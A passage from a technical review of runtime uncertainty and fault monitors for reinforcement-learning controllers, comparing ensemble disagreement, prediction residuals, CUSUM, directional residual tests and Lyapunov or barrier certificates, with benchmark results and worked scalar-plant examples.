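The paper's appendix reports tests of ensembles whose members never shared data. Each member trained on a quarter of the usual experience, with four times as many passes over it, and the researchers tested every group of four out of five networks. On Swimmer, single members earned an average reward of 170.64, but a group that averaged its actions earned 0.38. Swimming depends on rhythm, and two strokes half a cycle apart cancel out when averaged. Using one member to control the agent and the others only to measure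 disagreement would avoid this loss of reward, but it wouldn't improve the uncertainty signal. Across two MuJoCo tasks and two Atari games, policy disagreement had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.67, and critic disagreement only 0.16 to 0.34.

Scores that far below 0.5 mean that the critics disagreed more in familiar states than in unfamiliar ones. This is probably because each PPO critic predicts the reward of its own policy. If one policy earns more than another, their critics should give different values in a normal state, and both can be right. When a body has fallen over, both may correctly predict almost no reward. Disagreement between such critics is therefore not necessarily a sign of uncertainty.

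A broader search over training settings showed the same conflict between learning and diversity. Adding ensemble members improved detection, but the reward stagnated or fell slightly. Shorter experiments on HalfCheetah with two other on-policy algorithms, TRPO and A2C, gave weaker and more variable results. Bykovets and colleagues caution that ensembles have done better with algorithms that reuse stored experience.

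### Critics that share a policy

SAC belongs to that group. Its critics all evaluate the same policy and can learn from the same buffer, which removes two of PPO's problems. The standard algorithm already has two critics, and adding more is straightforward. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) trains several pairs of critics on one buffer, which differ because of their random starting weights and noise added in the optimiser. It uses the critics to improve training, but a monitor could measure their disagreement during operation.

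Critic disagreement works well for inputs that are plainly strange. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot whose language-model planner sometimes proposed impossible actions, such as picking up a table. Some critics gave these actions high values. The variance among critics was about ten times larger for invalid actions than for valid ones. Per-skill thresholds between 0.06 and 0.12 separated the two. The team had examples of invalid actions when it chose the thresholds.

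Altered physics is harder to detect. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) trained critics on recorded data from SAC policies and then changed the mass of a simulated ant. Two earlier ensemble methods, PBRL and RORL, failed to separate familiar masses from new ones. Two others, EDAC and DARL, separated them only at some stages of training.

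Their own method trains the critics on two datasets, one from the normal simulator and one from a simulator with altered physics. On the normal data, each critic Q learns in the usual way to match a target y, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. On the altered data, the training loss includes the term exp(−(Q − y)²/2δ²), where δ sets the scale. This term is largest when Q equals y, so training pushes Q away from y. As a result, the critics agree on the normal data and disagree on the altered data. In the ant experiment, the method distinguished familiar masses from new ones at every stage.

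The method requires examples of the kind of change it is supposed to detect, and the team altered only one parameter at a time. Trained critics keep giving the values they learned, so a change in physics affects their disagreement only if it changes the states or actions they receive. The team argues that the ensemble's variance will detect a change in physics because the correct values change, but that conclusion does not follow. Danesh and colleagues used the variance on previously recorded data to decide whether a policy was ready for a physical four-legged robot, not as an alarm while the robot walked.

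### Shared blind spots

Disagreement measures only the part of an ensemble's error that its members do not have in common. If the members predict values q₁ to qₖ with average q̄ and the correct value is y, then

average of (qᵢ − y)² = average of (qᵢ − q̄)² + (q̄ − y)².

The first term on the right is the disagreement and the second is the members' shared error. If three critics predict 9, 10 and 11 when the correct value is 20, the disagreement is 0.67 and the shared error is 100. Adding more members trained in the same way gives a better estimate of the first term but does not change the second.

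For this reason, Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, include the distance to the target in their estimate of epistemic uncertainty. They used the estimate to choose which stored experiences an Atari-playing agent should learn from again, and this worked better than several alternatives, including using disagreement alone. A training algorithm can measure the distance because it has recorded rewards to compare with its predictions. A runtime monitor has to wait for the plant to respond, and even then a critic's target relies partly on another prediction.

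Members share errors because the same gaps in the training data affect all of them, and members trained in one simulator all learn its mistakes. Members that receive the same sensor data also lack the same information, so Khan and Šiljak expect no disagreement when a change does not affect their inputs. Bootstrapping and random starting weights do not help with any of these problems. Using members with different inputs, model types or simulators would help more, but some disagreement would then come from those differences rather than from unfamiliar conditions.

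### Ensemble size and computing time

Measured disagreement is imprecise when an ensemble has few members. If the members' outputs were independent draws from a normal distribution, a standard deviation calculated from four of them would typically be off by about 40%, and from 15 by about 19%. This error does not average out over time, because the same networks keep running. Two equally well-trained ensembles of four can therefore give quite different readings in the same state, and a threshold chosen for one may not suit the other.

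Enlarging an ensemble can also affect control if the plant receives the members' average action. Jones and colleagues found that their robot arm became worse at inserting vials when the ensemble grew from 10 to 15 members, perhaps because averaging made the arm's movements too small to finish in time.

The control rate determines whether there is enough time for the computation. The chemistry arm acts 50 times a second, which leaves 20 milliseconds for each decision. The tokamak controller had 50 microseconds, so 100 dropout passes in sequence would get half a microsecond each, with no time left for the controller. Running the monitor every tenth step would give it more time, but the tokamak's vertical instability could roughly quadruple an error between readings.

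A graphics processor can run several small networks in parallel, so for such networks *ELLIPSE* (2026) is too broad in calling the delay from repeated passes prohibitive for real-time robotics. *ELLIPSE* instead uses a network that outputs its own uncertainty in one pass. In *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025), a training run with ten critics evaluated in parallel took 2.6 hours, while one with 1,000 dropout passes took 20.3 hours and learned less efficiently. These are training times, and a controller on a small embedded processor may not have the hardware for parallel evaluation.

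An ensemble of plant models can also use smaller members. *SINDy-RL* (Zolman, Fasel and colleagues, 2024) replaces neural networks with short equations. The engineer lists candidate terms, such as x, u, x² and sin x, and a regression keeps the few that explain the data. Repeating the fit on resampled data produces an ensemble that takes very little computation to run. For the scalar plant, each member would be a line of arithmetic with its own estimate of b. The ensemble would still need new measurements from the weakened plant to change any of those estimates.

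## Changes in inputs and changes in dynamics

Many plant faults change what happens next without changing the current observation, so an ensemble that receives only the current observation misses them. This is a serious problem for Premise 2, which requires the signal to rise when conditions differ from those in training.

### One observation, two plants

Some monitors compute their signal as z = g(o), where o is the current observation and g is fixed after training. Such a monitor gives the same signal for a healthy plant and a faulty one if both produce the same o. This holds for policy variance, disagreement among policies or critics, and random network distillation. It also holds for disagreement among dynamics models, because the policy computes their second input, the action, from o. Monte Carlo dropout makes the signal random, but the signal's distribution is the same for both plants.

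In the earlier scalar plant example, the three policies' disagreement at x = 0.5 stays at 0.041 when the actuator weakens. But the one-step residual, the difference between the next state a model predicted and the one the sensors measured, jumps from zero to 0.36 on the first step because the plant goes to 0.51 instead of the predicted 0.15.

A changed plant can eventually produce unusual observations, which can then raise disagreement. Bykovets and colleagues detected altered gravity and friction from disagreement among policies, probably because many of the altered bodies had time to end up in unfamiliar postures. For a safety alarm, this must happen while recovery is still possible. If training covered every x up to 1, the weakened scalar plant drifts through familiar states for 35 steps and reaches unfamiliar ones only at x = 1, which is also the edge of its recoverable set.

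The residual is also limited, because a plant resting at its target can have a serious fault that does not show in any measurement until the next disturbance. In this example the residual's size is 0.72|x|, since a weak actuator makes a difference only when the controller uses it. At x = 0.01 the residual is about 0.007, which ordinary sensor noise could hide.

### Policies that read a history

Many policies receive a history as well as the current observation. Anyone who knows the form of the scalar plant can calculate b = (0.51 − 0.6)/(−0.45) = 0.2 from the last two states and the action between them. But training a network only on the healthy plant does not reward it for using this information.

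The difference between the current state and the one the healthy plant would have reached is r = x − 1.2x₋ − u₋, where x₋ and u₋ are the previous state and action. During training r is always zero, so policies of the form u = −0.9x + cr fit equally well for every value of c. If three ensemble members end up with c = −0.2, 0 and 0.2, they agree perfectly on the healthy plant. After the fault r is 0.36, and the standard deviation of their actions rises from zero to 0.059. In this case, including the history makes the change in dynamics show up as an unfamiliar input, so disagreement reveals the fault. But if the training algorithm steers all three towards the same c, for example by penalizing large weights, they still agree after the fault.

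A network trained on plants with many values of b can learn to infer b from the history. The policy can then respond more strongly when the actuator is weak, and low disagreement is appropriate because the loop is stable. Rapid motor adaptation, a method for legged robots, works this way. Khan and Šiljak describe it as estimating friction, payload and terrain from about half a second of states and actions. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) calls this a proxy for system identification, the estimation of a plant's parameters from its measured behaviour. The paper objects that such encoders learn correlations between the history and the simulator's hidden parameters without learning to predict the plant's behaviour.

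The reply therefore holds when the actions in the history were large enough to reveal the change and training pushed the network to use them. For an ensemble alarm, the members must also react differently from one another to an unfamiliar history. Engineers can arrange the first two conditions for changes they foresee. But an alarm is most valuable for changes they did not foresee, and Khan and Šiljak's warning applies to those: training does not push a network to represent anything that stays constant throughout.

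### A slippery floor and a change of lighting

Khan and Šiljak tested an ensemble that did receive a short history, using Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block across a table. They used a world model, which is a learned model that predicts the consequences of actions, rather than a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A fixed image encoder turns each camera frame into a list of features. A predictor takes the features of the last three frames, the pusher's position and velocity, and the actions, and predicts the features of the next frame. Khan and Šiljak trained three such predictors on different samples of the data.

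The researchers ran 200 pairs of rollouts. The two rollouts in each pair started in the same state and used the same actions, but the researchers changed the conditions partway through one of them. At each step, the ensemble predicted one step ahead from real frames. A separate network converted the predicted features into a block position, so they could measure the physical error in pixels. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its value in the unchanged rollout.

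| Change | Physical error | One-step residual | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Shove of 80 pixels, at the step it occurs | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, where the block keeps sliding after a push, prediction error almost tripled while disagreement fell by about a quarter. The shove could not affect disagreement until a frame showed it. Two steps after the shove, with the displaced block in view, disagreement was 0.74 times its normal value. The largest rise in disagreement, to 1.13 times normal, came from a lighting change that left the physics identical. Making the arm sluggish affected neither the signals nor the physical error, so there was little for an alarm to detect.

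At a threshold that gave false alarms in 5% of unchanged rollouts, disagreement flagged 2% of rollouts with a slippery floor and 3% of rollouts with a shove, so alarms were less frequent with these changes than without them. The residual flagged 85% of the shoves as they happened.

Disagreement also rises with the block's speed, which could distort these comparisons. But the block moved almost twice as far per step on the slippery floor, so its speed should have raised disagreement there. When Khan and Šiljak compared only steps with similar displacement, disagreement was lower on the slippery floor in all five groups, at 0.55 to 0.86 times the normal level. An apparent effect of friction in a separate set of runs mostly disappeared under the same check, and they do not count it as evidence.

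To find the cause, they gave the same three frames to a small classifier, which distinguished the slippery floor from the normal one with an AUROC of 0.77. The image features therefore contained at least some evidence of the change, though the classifier may have relied on where the block had ended up rather than how it moved. Next they replaced the two older frames with copies of the current one, which removed all information about the block's motion. On the slippery floor, this changed the prediction error by less than 3%. Replacing the older frames with frames from a different rollout raised the error by 6% to 65% and disagreement by 24% to 28%. The predictors therefore used the content of the older frames but made little use of the movement between them.

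The reason is that in the training data the block moved only while the pusher touched it and friction never varied, so the current frame and the action nearly determined the next frame. The block's motion was redundant, like r in the scalar example. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble would not help, because no member represents the quantity that changed. That seems right for members that do not use motion, but Khan and Šiljak did not test more varied ensembles, and members can differ in how they treat redundant inputs, as in the scalar example.

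Disagreement was informative under familiar conditions. For one-step predictions, its rank correlation with physical error was 0.56, and its AUROC for identifying the worst quarter of predictions was 0.80. When the model predicted many steps from its own output, the correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15.

The evidence comes from one simulated task and three members trained for about 5% of the published model's training steps. More training would change the absolute level of disagreement, and therefore the alarm rates, but would be less likely to change the explanation, because the published model was just as insensitive to the missing motion. The network that measured block positions was also imprecise, with a typical error of 4.8 pixels compared with a prediction error of 7.9 pixels. Correcting for its bias increased the slippery floor's estimated effect on physical error to 3.04 times normal.

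### Disagreement in other world models

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, found a similar failure with a recurrent world model, which carries a memory of past observations from step to step. They trained it on a simulated car that moved at only one speed, then added a region where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. An ensemble's disagreement was no higher inside the region than outside it. In the run they examined closely, the disagreement stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The one-step residual rose sharply as soon as the car entered the region.

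Disagreement did work in one of their experiments on a physical robot arm. The arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and safety software could intervene if it predicted a miss. When the recorded motion suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, software based on disagreement prevented many of the failures. The jerk was an unfamiliar action, and the ensemble takes actions as input. When the team fed the model camera images ten frames old, software based on the residual rescued about twice as many failing runs as the best alternative. Each old image looked normal but didn't match the current action.

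Disagreement can also fail to indicate error when actions are unfamiliar. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, trained five predictors on a simulated running body, again with a fixed image encoder. For actions like those of a trained policy, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the error in the predicted image features. For random actions, the correlation was 0.027, indistinguishable from zero. Disagreement may still have been higher overall for random actions, but within that group it did not indicate which predictions were worst. Vakalis measured error in image features, not physical units, so even the higher correlation does not show that disagreement tracks error in predicting the body's movement.

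Vakalis also tried combining disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data. The combined score ranked errors better than disagreement alone in the family of models used to design it. In two other families it did slightly worse, with correlations of 0.756 against 0.776 and 0.388 against 0.417. Engineers may therefore need to retest a correction that works for one model before using it with another.

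Vakalis compares these results with those in *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026), which studied recurrent world models on four simulated control tasks. The models started in unfamiliar states and predicted 50 steps without new observations. Disagreement between ensemble members began high but soon fell to its normal level, while the error in the predicted body position kept growing. The predicted movement had drifted back towards situations common in training, where the members agree. The models also overestimated the reward. In a comparison model that worked directly with joint positions and velocities, disagreement and error grew together.

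The effect may be specific to recurrent models. Vakalis found that imagined movements drifted towards the training data but could not establish the full pattern. In Khan and Šiljak's experiment, disagreement kept rising over 50 imagined steps. The effect mainly concerns monitors that look ahead for early warning. Real observations correct a monitor that receives them at every step, and Berger and colleagues found that the error then shrank.

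### Comparing predictions with measurements

A residual detector needs a model f of the plant. PPO and SAC do not produce one, so the engineer has to train it separately, usually on recorded data from the healthy plant. After each step the detector computes the size of s′ − f(s, a), where s′ is the measured next state.

Random disturbances also produce residuals. The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM, of Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, allows for them. Each network in the ensemble outputs a Gaussian distribution over next states. The detector draws several samples from every network, and its score is the squared distance from the measured state to the nearest sample:

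z = minₘ,ₖ ‖s′ − ŝ′ₘ,ₖ‖²,

where m numbers the networks and k the samples. If the plant is noisy, the samples spread out, and a normal outcome is likely to have one nearby. The score is high only if none of the networks produced anything like what happened. The disadvantage is that uncertain networks also spread their samples widely, so the detector becomes more lenient where the model knows least.

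*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) also uses a learned model of how the plant moves from state to state. The aim is to detect both states the agent rarely met in training and changes in the environment's dynamics.

Small faults may never produce a single striking residual. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence over time:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k).

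Here eₜ is the size of the residual, ν is its average under normal conditions, and k is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from accumulating. Suppose ν and k are both 0.05 and the alarm sounds when g reaches 0.5. A steady residual of 0.36 adds 0.26 per step and triggers the alarm on the second step. A steady residual of 0.15 adds 0.05 per step and triggers it on the tenth, even if single residuals of 0.15 are common under normal conditions.

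The choice of reference level affects whether a monitor detects gradual change. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) monitors an agent that is still learning, so its prediction errors change even when the plant does not. One-step surprise on fresh data proved too weak and noisy a signal, so the method compares the model's training loss with a sliding baseline. Because the baseline moves, gradual learning raises no alarm, but slow wear in a machine might not either. A CUSUM with a fixed ν would accumulate evidence of slow wear.

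### Results by type of fault

In their lunar-lander benchmark, Mittag and colleagues recorded 20 flights of 500 steps for each of nine faults, with the fault beginning a third of the way through the flight. They compared the scores after that point with scores from a fault-free flight at the same time steps, because several detectors' scores rise towards the end of any flight. When they compared late steps with early ones in fault-free flights, disagreement and four other detectors had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68.

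The table gives the best detector for each fault and its average delay. A delay of 334 steps, the maximum, means the alarm never sounded before the end. "Window statistics" are summaries of recent observations, such as averages and trends. "State density" measures how common a state was in normal flights.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 |
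| Sensors dropping out | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Sensor readings shuffled in time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift in sensor readings | State density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Delayed observations | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Stuck actuator | State density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Exaggerated motion | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Exaggerated motion, only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |
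| Gradually exaggerated motion | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |

The first five faults affect only the recorded observations, and the last four change how the lander responds. Four of the five observation faults were almost trivial to detect. The exception was delayed observations, where each observation looks normal on its own, as with the old camera images in Cao and Bansal's experiment. Among the dynamics faults, the stuck actuator soon pushed the lander into unusual states, so a detector that used only states did best. PEDM ranked highest on the other three.

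Ensemble disagreement was not the best detector for any fault. The paper gives results by fault only for the leading detectors and reports averages and ranges for disagreement, so it does not directly show whether disagreement detects observation faults better or worse than dynamics faults. Its score can be no higher than the best detector's, which was 0.636 when only the main engine's effect changed and 0.697 when observations were delayed. At a threshold that caught 95% of abnormal steps, disagreement also flagged between 6% and 94% of normal steps, depending on the fault, compared with about 95% for a detector no better than chance.

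PEDM was slow to raise alarms despite its high AUROCs because the team had set its threshold at the highest score seen in normal validation data, and many abnormal scores stayed below that. Window statistics detected the exaggerated motion after 27 steps on average, with an AUROC of 0.899. PEDM also did worse on smaller changes. Its AUROC was 0.927 when the fault multiplied each movement by 2.2, but only 0.608 when the factor was 1.15.

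CUSUM averaged 0.495, no better than chance, and did not score highest even on gradual change, for which it seems well suited. This is weak evidence against the method because its performance depends heavily on what it accumulates, and the benchmark allows prediction errors, rewards or other features. All the results come from one policy and one simulated machine.

A detector can also infer changed dynamics from a window of observations without modelling the plant. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, use just two statistics for each sensor, calculated over the last ten readings. One is the mean. The other measures how similar the latest reading is to the earlier ones:

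k = s · exp(−Σᵢ(x_latest − xᵢ)²/σ²),

where s and σ are settings. An isolation forest, a standard algorithm for finding unusual data points, scores each pair of statistics, and the detector averages the scores over all sensors. In the scalar plant, the mean of the ten readings starting at x = 0.5 is 0.07 with the healthy actuator and 0.55 with the weakened one. The window reveals the fault because the state fails to return to the target, but several readings have to arrive first.

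Aljaafari and colleagues compared DEEDEE with PEDM on simulated control tasks. In one set of tests, they added noise that persisted from step to step. When the noise affected the plant's dynamics, DEEDEE scored between 0.70 and 0.87, while PEDM scored between 0.50 and 0.66. A likely reason is that each disturbance was too small to stand out as a single residual, but the noise persisted long enough to change the statistics of the window.

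Large, abrupt faults gave the opposite result on Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm. The table shows AUROCs for severe faults.

| Severe fault on Reacher | PEDM | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|
| Commands scaled | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Noise added to commands | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Constant offset in commands | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Changed body mass | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| External force | 0.98 | 0.65 |

For minor versions of these faults, DEEDEE did better on four of the five. On Pusher, another simulated arm, it did better in nine of ten tests. A monitor would benefit from both approaches, because a one-step residual detects large faults quickly and a window can detect small ones that persist.

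### The direction of the residual

Small faults are hard to detect partly because most detectors use only the size of the residual. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Uncertain Is My Action?* that a weaker actuator can even make the residual smaller. A learned model's own errors tend to be larger when the plant moves further. A weaker actuator moves the plant less, so the model's errors may shrink by more than the fault adds to the residual.

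Their alternative checks whether the residual points in the direction that an actuator fault would produce. In the scalar plant, changing b by δ changes the next state by δu, so the signed residual is r = δu + ε, where ε is the model's error. The ratio

Σur / Σu²

summed over recent steps estimates δ. For the weakened actuator at x = 0.5, u is −0.45 and r is 0.36, which gives −0.8, exactly the loss in b.

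The advantage is greatest for small faults. Suppose b falls by 0.1, u stays near −0.45, and ε is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average of r² rises from 0.0100 to 0.0120, a shift of 0.14 standard deviations, while the average of ur shifts by 0.45 standard deviations. A detector that uses only the size of the residual would therefore need about ten times as many steps to reach the same confidence as one that uses ur.

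Li and colleagues applied the same idea to world models that use camera images. They calculated how each distortion of the commands, such as a rotation or a loss of strength, would change the model's prediction, then tested whether the residuals over a window pointed in the same direction as any of those changes. They tried 254 distortions in three simulated tasks. For the weakest ones, the size of the residual had an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.60. Their directional test beat the strongest alternative by 0.04 to 0.21, except where every method was near its maximum.

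They also tested the method on a physical robot arm after offsetting its base joint by 10 degrees, which the joint sensors could not detect. The method used images from the wrist camera to estimate a rotation of 10.1 degrees. Correcting the commands by that amount reduced the typical error in reaching a target from 36–38 millimetres to 3.0–5.5 millimetres, about the same as the arm's normal variation between attempts.

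The model's own errors vary between sessions, and Li and colleagues prove that a fault smaller than this variation is undetectable within a session, however many attempts the robot makes. Measurements from the healthy arm in the same session can remove the problem, but an operator can collect them only before the fault occurs. The method assumes that the fault distorts the commands. A slippery floor does not, so it would show up only in the part of the residual that no distortion of the commands can explain.

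## Why uncertainty and instability can come apart

A monitor that detects every change in the plant could still be a poor stability alarm, because many changes are harmless. In the scalar plant, weakening the actuator from b = 1 to b = 0.2 produces a one-step residual of the same size, 0.72|x|, as strengthening it from b = 1 to b = 1.8. The weakened loop multiplies each deviation by 1.02 per step, so the plant drifts away from the target, while the strengthened loop multiplies it by −0.42, so the plant overshoots but settles within a few steps. The sign of the residual distinguishes these two cases, but it can't identify instability in general, because an even stronger actuator also makes the loop unstable. Premise 3, that lost stability comes with ignorance, therefore needs separate evidence.

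### Four combinations

Uncertainty can be low or high, and the loop can be stable or unstable. All four combinations occur.

| | Stable loop | Unstable loop |
|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty | A robot arm repeats a practised movement. | A controller that overcorrects swings a cart from side to side, further each time, through positions it met often in training. |
| High uncertainty | A gust swings a crane's load further than it ever swung in training, but gravity and friction bring it back. | A humanoid robot trips on an unfamiliar obstacle and starts to fall. |

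An uncertainty alarm works correctly for the arm and the humanoid, but it misses the swinging cart and goes off unnecessarily when the gust hits the crane.

The cart behaves like the scalar plant with b = 2.5, where each step multiplies the deviation by 1.2 − 2.25 = −1.05. From x = 0.1, the plant swings from side to side, 5% further at each step, and x passes 1 after 48 steps. The swings level off a little above 1, where the actuator reaches its limit, but they never die out. Until x passes 1, disagreement among the three policies in the earlier ensemble is at most 0.082, the same as for ordinary deviations of the healthy plant. The policies agree because training covered these positions, and their actions were right for the plant they trained on.

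In a simulated case of the same kind, *Learning When to Act* (2026) tested a conventional linear controller that holds each command for a fixed time. The controller failed to balance either a pendulum or a pole on a cart at normal mass, but it balanced both at 1.3 times that mass. A heavier plant accelerates less in response to the same command, so the controller stopped overcorrecting. In the scalar plant, dividing b = 2.5 by 1.3 changes the factor from −1.05 to −0.53. A novelty detector would have raised an alarm about the heavier plant, even though the controller could balance it and not the normal one.

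The direction of a change can matter more than its size. In the same paper's tests of learned controllers, a safety mechanism intervened on 30% of steps when the pendulum was 30% lighter than normal, but on only 5% when it was 30% heavier.

The crane corresponds to the earlier gust that moves the healthy scalar plant to x = 3 and raises the three policies' disagreement. But all three policies command more than the actuator's limit of 1, so the plant receives the same full push towards the target whichever policy controls it. That push reduces the deviation, as would any push towards the target stronger than 0.6.

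To avoid alarms in such harmless situations, the failure detector of Römer and colleagues requires both novelty and high action entropy. It still predicted 91% of failures, with far fewer false alarms than a version that needed only one of the two signals. That version is quicker and misses fewer failures, so they suggest it for cases where a failure could hurt someone.

### What correlation an alarm would need

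An uncertainty signal can indicate instability only if it is high in most states from which the loop is about to diverge and low in most states from which it recovers. This must also hold when comparing the same state across different plants. Otherwise the signal may only measure distance from the target, as the disagreement among the three scalar policies does.

A single correlation coefficient can hide a failure to meet these conditions because it depends on the mix of faults in the test. Suppose a test contains 900 stable cases and 100 unstable ones. The monitor flags every sudden shove but only 5% of slow drifts, the same rate as for stable cases. If 80 of the unstable cases are shoves and 20 are drifts, the correlation between alarm and instability is 0.69. With 20 shoves and 80 drifts, the same monitor's correlation falls to 0.22.

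No published study seems to have measured how well a controller's uncertainty correlates with closed-loop stability. The closest work measures task success. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) trained small ensembles of large robot policies by imitation and measured how much the members disagreed at each stage of generating an action. This disagreement predicted task performance more reliably than other uncertainty estimates, and it detected failures with an accuracy 8 percentage points higher than existing methods. But a robot can fail a task while its control loop is stable, for example by picking up the wrong object.

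*Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) comes closer to measuring stability by combining entropy with an indicator of oscillation. The method gives entropy more weight at steps where any component of the action reverses sign, and less weight during steady motion. This helps with the crane, but not with a confident controller in a growing oscillation, because a large weight on an entropy near zero still gives a score near zero. It also gives no extra weight to the slow drift at b = 0.2, where the action never changes sign.

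The altered loops that Tariq and colleagues studied cannot be used to measure the correlation between uncertainty and instability, because the team tested convergence directly and found no unstable loops. All 300 loops that they screened passed their test for stability near the goal, and the 55 that they analysed in detail converged from every sampled start. Any alarm triggered by the errors in these loops would therefore have been false.

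### Lyapunov functions and regions of attraction

Control theory has a more direct test. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. As *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) explains, a strict decrease in V away from the target implies that the plant converges to it. For a plant that moves in steps, the decrease condition is

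V(x') − V(x) < 0 for every x other than the target.

For the scalar plant, V(x) = x² works. With the healthy actuator, x' = 0.3x, so V changes by 0.09x² − x² = −0.91x². With the weakened actuator, V changes by 1.0404x² − x² = +0.0404x². At x = 0.5, V rises from 0.25 to 0.2601 in one step. In the growing oscillation at b = 2.5, it rises to 0.2756. A monitor that computes V from sensor readings can therefore detect both failures while the policies still agree. Noise makes this harder. An error of 0.01 in the second reading would hide the rise at b = 0.2, so a real monitor would have to combine evidence from several steps.

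A badly chosen V also causes false alarms. Consider a plant with two state variables, x and y, whose values at the next step are x' = 0.5x + 2y and y' = 0.5y. The plant always returns to zero, but V = x² + y² first rises from 1 to 4.25 when the plant starts at x = 0, y = 1. From the same start, V = x² + 8y² falls from 8 to 6 to 4.5. For a neural policy and a complicated plant, nobody can find such a function by inspection.

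*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) adds a learned correction to the policy's value function, which predicts its long-run reward. The method requires the corrected function to decrease only on average over several steps, because a decrease at every step is hard to certify for a trained policy. This condition was enough to certify policies on standard simulated benchmarks. A runtime monitor based on it could detect a violation only after those steps had passed.

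Tariq and colleagues define V as the sum of squared distances to the goal along the policy's whole future path. It follows that

V(x) = (distance from x)² + V(x').

For the healthy scalar plant, the solution is V = x²/0.91, or about 1.1x². With a weakened actuator, the sum is infinite because the distances never shrink. More generally, if the loop is stable near the goal, V is finite exactly in the region of attraction. A neural network can learn V from single steps because the equation involves only a state and its successor.

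A region of attraction depends on both the plant and the policy, while the recoverable set depends only on the plant and its actuators. With the actuator limited to |u| ≤ 1, the healthy policy returns the scalar plant to its target from any |x| below 5, which is the entire recoverable set. At b = 0.2, the same policy can't return the plant to its target from any other state, although a stronger response could still do so from any |x| below 1.

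### A certificate belongs to one plant

A certificate is a function such as V that satisfies the required conditions throughout a region, which proves that the policy works there. Those conditions depend on the plant's dynamics. *Learning to Adapt* (2026) states that the decrease condition holds for specific values of parameters such as mass, friction and payload, and that a change in them may invalidate it.

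Suppose an engineer has proved that the healthy scalar plant recovers from every |x| below 5. If the actuator weakens to b = 0.5, the loop remains stable near the target, but at x = 3 the actuator's maximum push of 0.5 cannot offset the plant's growth. The state moves to 3.1 and then 3.22, and V = x² rises from 9 to 9.61 in the first step. The region of attraction now ends at |x| = 2.5. The proof assumes b = 1, so it remains correct but does not apply to the weakened plant.

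A broken certificate does not prove instability either. When Tariq and colleagues rotated the commands of their simulated policies, the old region no longer met the certificate's conditions in 21 of 32 loops, including all 16 with rotations of 30 or 40 degrees. Yet all 32 loops converged from every sampled start. The team could compute a new region without retraining the policy, but they first had to identify the actuator error, and training the new function took 2.5 to 6.7 hours. They formally verified the new regions only for rotations in a plane. For the other systems, they relied on sampling and a search for counterexamples.

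### Checking and repairing certificates at runtime

A monitor can check a certificate's conditions on the states a plant actually visits, even if nobody has a model of the plant. An early example dates from December 2024. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, did this for simulated drones and ships whose policies and certificates were both neural networks. They worked mainly with a barrier function B, which certifies that the plant stays out of unsafe states. It must be negative in every unsafe state and non-negative at the start, and wherever it is non-negative it must satisfy

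dB/dt + B ≥ 0.

B may fall, but the rate at which it can fall shrinks to zero as B does, so B never becomes negative. (Control barrier functions use a similar condition to choose safe actions.) The first monitor estimates dB/dt from two readings 0.1 seconds apart and flags violations. The second estimates how soon the plant could violate the conditions or become unsafe, given its greatest possible acceleration. In example runs, the second monitor's estimates indicated a barrier violation before they indicated an unsafe state, which would give an operator some warning.

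The team then added the flagged states to the training data and retrained the policy and the barrier function together. In a test with a delivery drone among 1,024 others, the drone kept a safe distance 93.99% of the time before retraining and 99.13% afterwards. Retraining on unsafe states alone reached only 96.61%, so the certificate violations supplied useful extra data.

The results are less encouraging for using the condition on dB/dt as an alarm. Before the repair, the condition held only 45.38% of the time. An alarm on every violation would have sounded for more than half of the flight, mostly while the drone was at a safe distance. After the repair, the condition held about 91% of the time, so alarms would still be frequent. Yu and colleagues offer no guarantee that a repaired policy or certificate is correct, and they recommend starting from a policy that is already safe at least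 90% of the time.

### Learning which states are recoverable

Another type of monitor predicts whether a particular fallback controller could still rescue the plant. Engineers run the fallback in simulation from many starting states, record whether it succeeds, and train the monitor directly on those outcomes.

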